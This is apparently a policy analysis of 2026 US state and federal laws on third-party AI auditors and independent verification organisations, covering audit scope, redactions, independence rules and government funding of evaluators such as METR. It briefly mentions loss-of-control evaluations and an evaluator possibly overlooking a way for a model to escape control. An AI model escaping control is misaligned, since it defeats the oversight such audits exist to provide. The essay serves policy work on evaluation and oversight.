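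The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028. The rule applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

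Under the Act, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and disclosure, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. This is narrower than Kalkar and colleagues suggest when they describe the audits as being for "catastrophic risk assessments". The developer writes the framework, and might promise outside testing only after a large jump in capability. If its own staff then decided that no jump had occurred, an auditor who found that they had followed the procedure could report full compliance, although no outsider had tested anything.

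Such an audit would still be useful because developers make many promises that outsiders can't verify, such as those about how they protect a model's weights or who reviews release decisions. A government evaluator could rely on the audit to check these promises and use other evidence to judge what the model can do.

The auditor also has a legal right, which commissioned evaluators usually lack, to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding later.

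The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the same redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too.

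Illinois officials can't check whether a redaction was justified, because no provision of the Act obliges a developer to give them the unredacted audit report. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, since the Act exempts any in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, but that would come too late to affect a release. Since the law already protects unredacted copies from public disclosure, requiring developers to give them to the state routinely would have added little burden.

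The Act also bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state of a danger. It does not protect auditors in the same way, and the developer may bind them to confidentiality. An auditor who found an urgent problem might have to depend on the developer to report it.

A developer that skips its audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, which is small for companies of this size. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with $5 billion in turnover up to $150 million for refusing access. Most large developers will probably comply despite the small fine, because missing an audit would embarrass them.

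Another limit is that yearly audits can miss new models. A developer that releases a model every 60 days would release six between audits. A government could still use last year's audit as evidence of how well the company follows its own rules, but not as evidence about a model that didn't exist at the time.

### Approving the evaluators

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts must take part in the working groups that advise on the criteria. The engineers will bring knowledge that officials lack, but their involvement also gives developers a say in the criteria for their own evaluators.

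SB 813 has the most thoughtful test of independence among the state laws. The criteria are whether an IVO has any operational or management dependence on the company it assesses and whether it can reach conclusions free of that company's control. Applied strictly, this test would cover more than fees. An evaluator might fail if it couldn't do its other research without a developer's free tokens, or if it needed the developer's approval to publish. But the agency only has to "consider" these criteria, so the test's strictness depends largely on the rules the agency writes.

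SB 813 does not require developers to use an IVO. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. It does not have to report its findings, so a government would learn which evaluators were qualified but nothing about the models they had tested.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an evaluator that only tested a model's hacking ability could avoid registering.

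Legislators weakened the limits on auditors moving to and from the companies they audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), earlier versions barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law has a general ban on ties that would impair independence and bars auditors from seeking a job with the client during the audit, but they could apply within days of finishing. A one-year wait would have been hard on such a small field, but a shorter one would at least have kept auditors from negotiating a job immediately after the audit.

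The Californian bill, SB 813, also shows how a clean report can help a developer in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under an early version, a certified developer sued for injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to overcome that presumption. In the final law, an audit that meets an identified standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

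This was a good change because a presumption would have made courts rely on the evaluator by default, giving developers a strong reason to find one that certified easily. Insurers responded similarly when private credit ratings could lower their capital requirements. Developers still benefit from getting a careful assessment when courts can weigh the evidence for themselves.

Connecticut has kept some of this incentive. HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, starts a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Participation is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. With at most five IVOs, the department could read every assessment closely and see whether one IVO approved far more systems than the others. Virginia has only ordered a study of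 whether IVOs would be useful, and a bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license them.

### Congress and the White House

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have put forward two federal proposals. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced the earlier one on 4 June. It was a draft for comment, not a formal bill. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would have CAISI certify IVOs and require large developers to retain one. Audits would be twice a year, and IVOs would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

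Immunity would avoid what happened in 2010, when credit rating agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings after Congress made the agencies easier to sue. It would also leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work, which is a weak threat while there are so few evaluators. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry objected to other parts of the draft, namely its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

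On 23 July, the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill was still in committee in September. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own framework, much as in Illinois. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

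Under this bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might be very good at measuring whether a model can help build a weapon but have no special ability to compare that danger with the value of faster medical research. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs shouldn't decide which risks justify government action, but an IVO's verdict would come close to doing that here. Officials could reduce the problem by asking IVOs to report the risks and benefits separately, and then making the comparison themselves.

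An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule gives IVOs a stronger incentive to be candid than anything in the state laws. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves, which would make serious warnings harder to notice. The incentive works only if someone later discovers that the safeguards were inadequate.

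IVOs would also have to report their funding and show independence from the whole AI industry. A firm like Faculty, whose parent company sells Anthropic's tools, would probably struggle to qualify. But almost any IVO would earn money by assessing AI companies, so the Commerce Department would have to decide which income is compatible with independence and whether free use of models counts as funding.

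DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the June draft of the federal act could override all three state laws on advanced AI. Illinois would accept some federal rules in place of its own, but only if they included equivalent or stricter audits. If Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits, the state could not prevent this, and the 2028 audits might never take place.

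Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that the AI developer Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A finding that a model was becoming steadily more dangerous would have no legal effect until the danger was imminent, which could leave officials little time to act.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". No agency can punish a company for breaking it. A government evaluator could still ask each signatory for its auditor's contract and full report, and a public refusal would at least show how the company interpreted its commitment.

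### What government evaluators do now

Officials themselves did most of the government testing that developers describe in their system cards, such as UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. Government reliance on evaluations commissioned by developers is much harder to see. If UK AISI decided not to test a model for biological risks because SecureBio had already done so, it would have no result to publish, and the system card would list SecureBio's test. An outsider couldn't tell whether UK AISI had relied on that test or run out of time. A government evaluator could make this reliance visible by stating, in a line or two for each model, which risks it had tested, which it had left to others and whose work it had accepted.

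Government evaluators also have limited power. UK AISI has no legal right to demand a model before release, so it depends on agreements with developers, as METR does. A commerce secretary created CAISI, and the Great American AI Act would have given it a basis in law. An institute that harshly criticised a commissioned evaluation might worry about losing access to the developer's next model.

Governments help evaluators improve. The international network wrote its guidance to support a growing number of third-party evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network plans to cover AI agents next. Its French member, INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with light testing before deciding whether to go deeper. A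 government could apply the same advice to a commissioned report, since repeating a test has little point if no plausible finding would change the government's decision.

The guidance is voluntary, and an evaluator that follows it may still have been hired on poor terms, but officials can compare a report with it. They should be careful about crediting an evaluator merely for using methods their own institute recommended, since a flaw in the guidance would then appear in the evaluator's work and officials reviewing that work would miss it too.

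### Can a government judge an evaluator it funds?

Governments have ties to evaluators too. UK AISI helps to fund METR through a grant, though METR doesn't give the amount. The European AI Office pays METR for advice on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR also belongs to a Californian task force on cybersecurity and to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

These payments make an evaluator less dependent on developers, and they let the funder ask to see how the organisation works. The people who gave METR a grant may know its strengths and weaknesses better than anyone else in government.

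Officials also have a reason to think well of METR, because concluding that it was too close to Anthropic would mean admitting that a public grant had gone to a compromised organisation. Those who work with METR's staff every week may also find it hard to question them, just as evaluators embedded at a developer may find it hard to criticise its employees.

Government funding of an evaluator can cause a different bias from developer funding. A developer generally wants to hear that its model is safe. A government has no obvious reason to want that finding, unless it is also trying to promote its AI industry, but it does have a reason to trust an evaluator it funds, whatever the finding. Officials are therefore likely to check too little. They may accept a summary when they should have asked for the working papers, or skip a test they would have run if the report had come from an evaluator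 they didn't fund.

The European contract raises a more specific problem if a developer names METR as its external evaluator for loss of control. The AI Office would read METR's findings using methods that METR had advised on, and would probably consider the work well designed. It might be right, but if METR had overlooked a way for a model to escape control, the Office could easily have overlooked it too.

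Most of the independence rules don't address government funding of evaluators. Article 92, SB 315 and SB 813 cover ties to AI companies or to the party being assessed. AB 1405 has a general clause that might cover government money, and the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose all their funding sources. Developers are also unlikely to raise the issue, since they benefit when officials trust the evaluators they have chosen.

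A government that funds an evaluator probably can't judge the evaluator's independence neutrally, though it can still judge the evaluator's work on a particular model. It could ask another country's institute, one that has never paid the evaluator, to assess its independence. Even the smaller members of the international network could do this, because reading a contract and a list of funders takes no computing power or access to a secret model. The funding government could then publish the institute's assessment alongside the size of its own grant.
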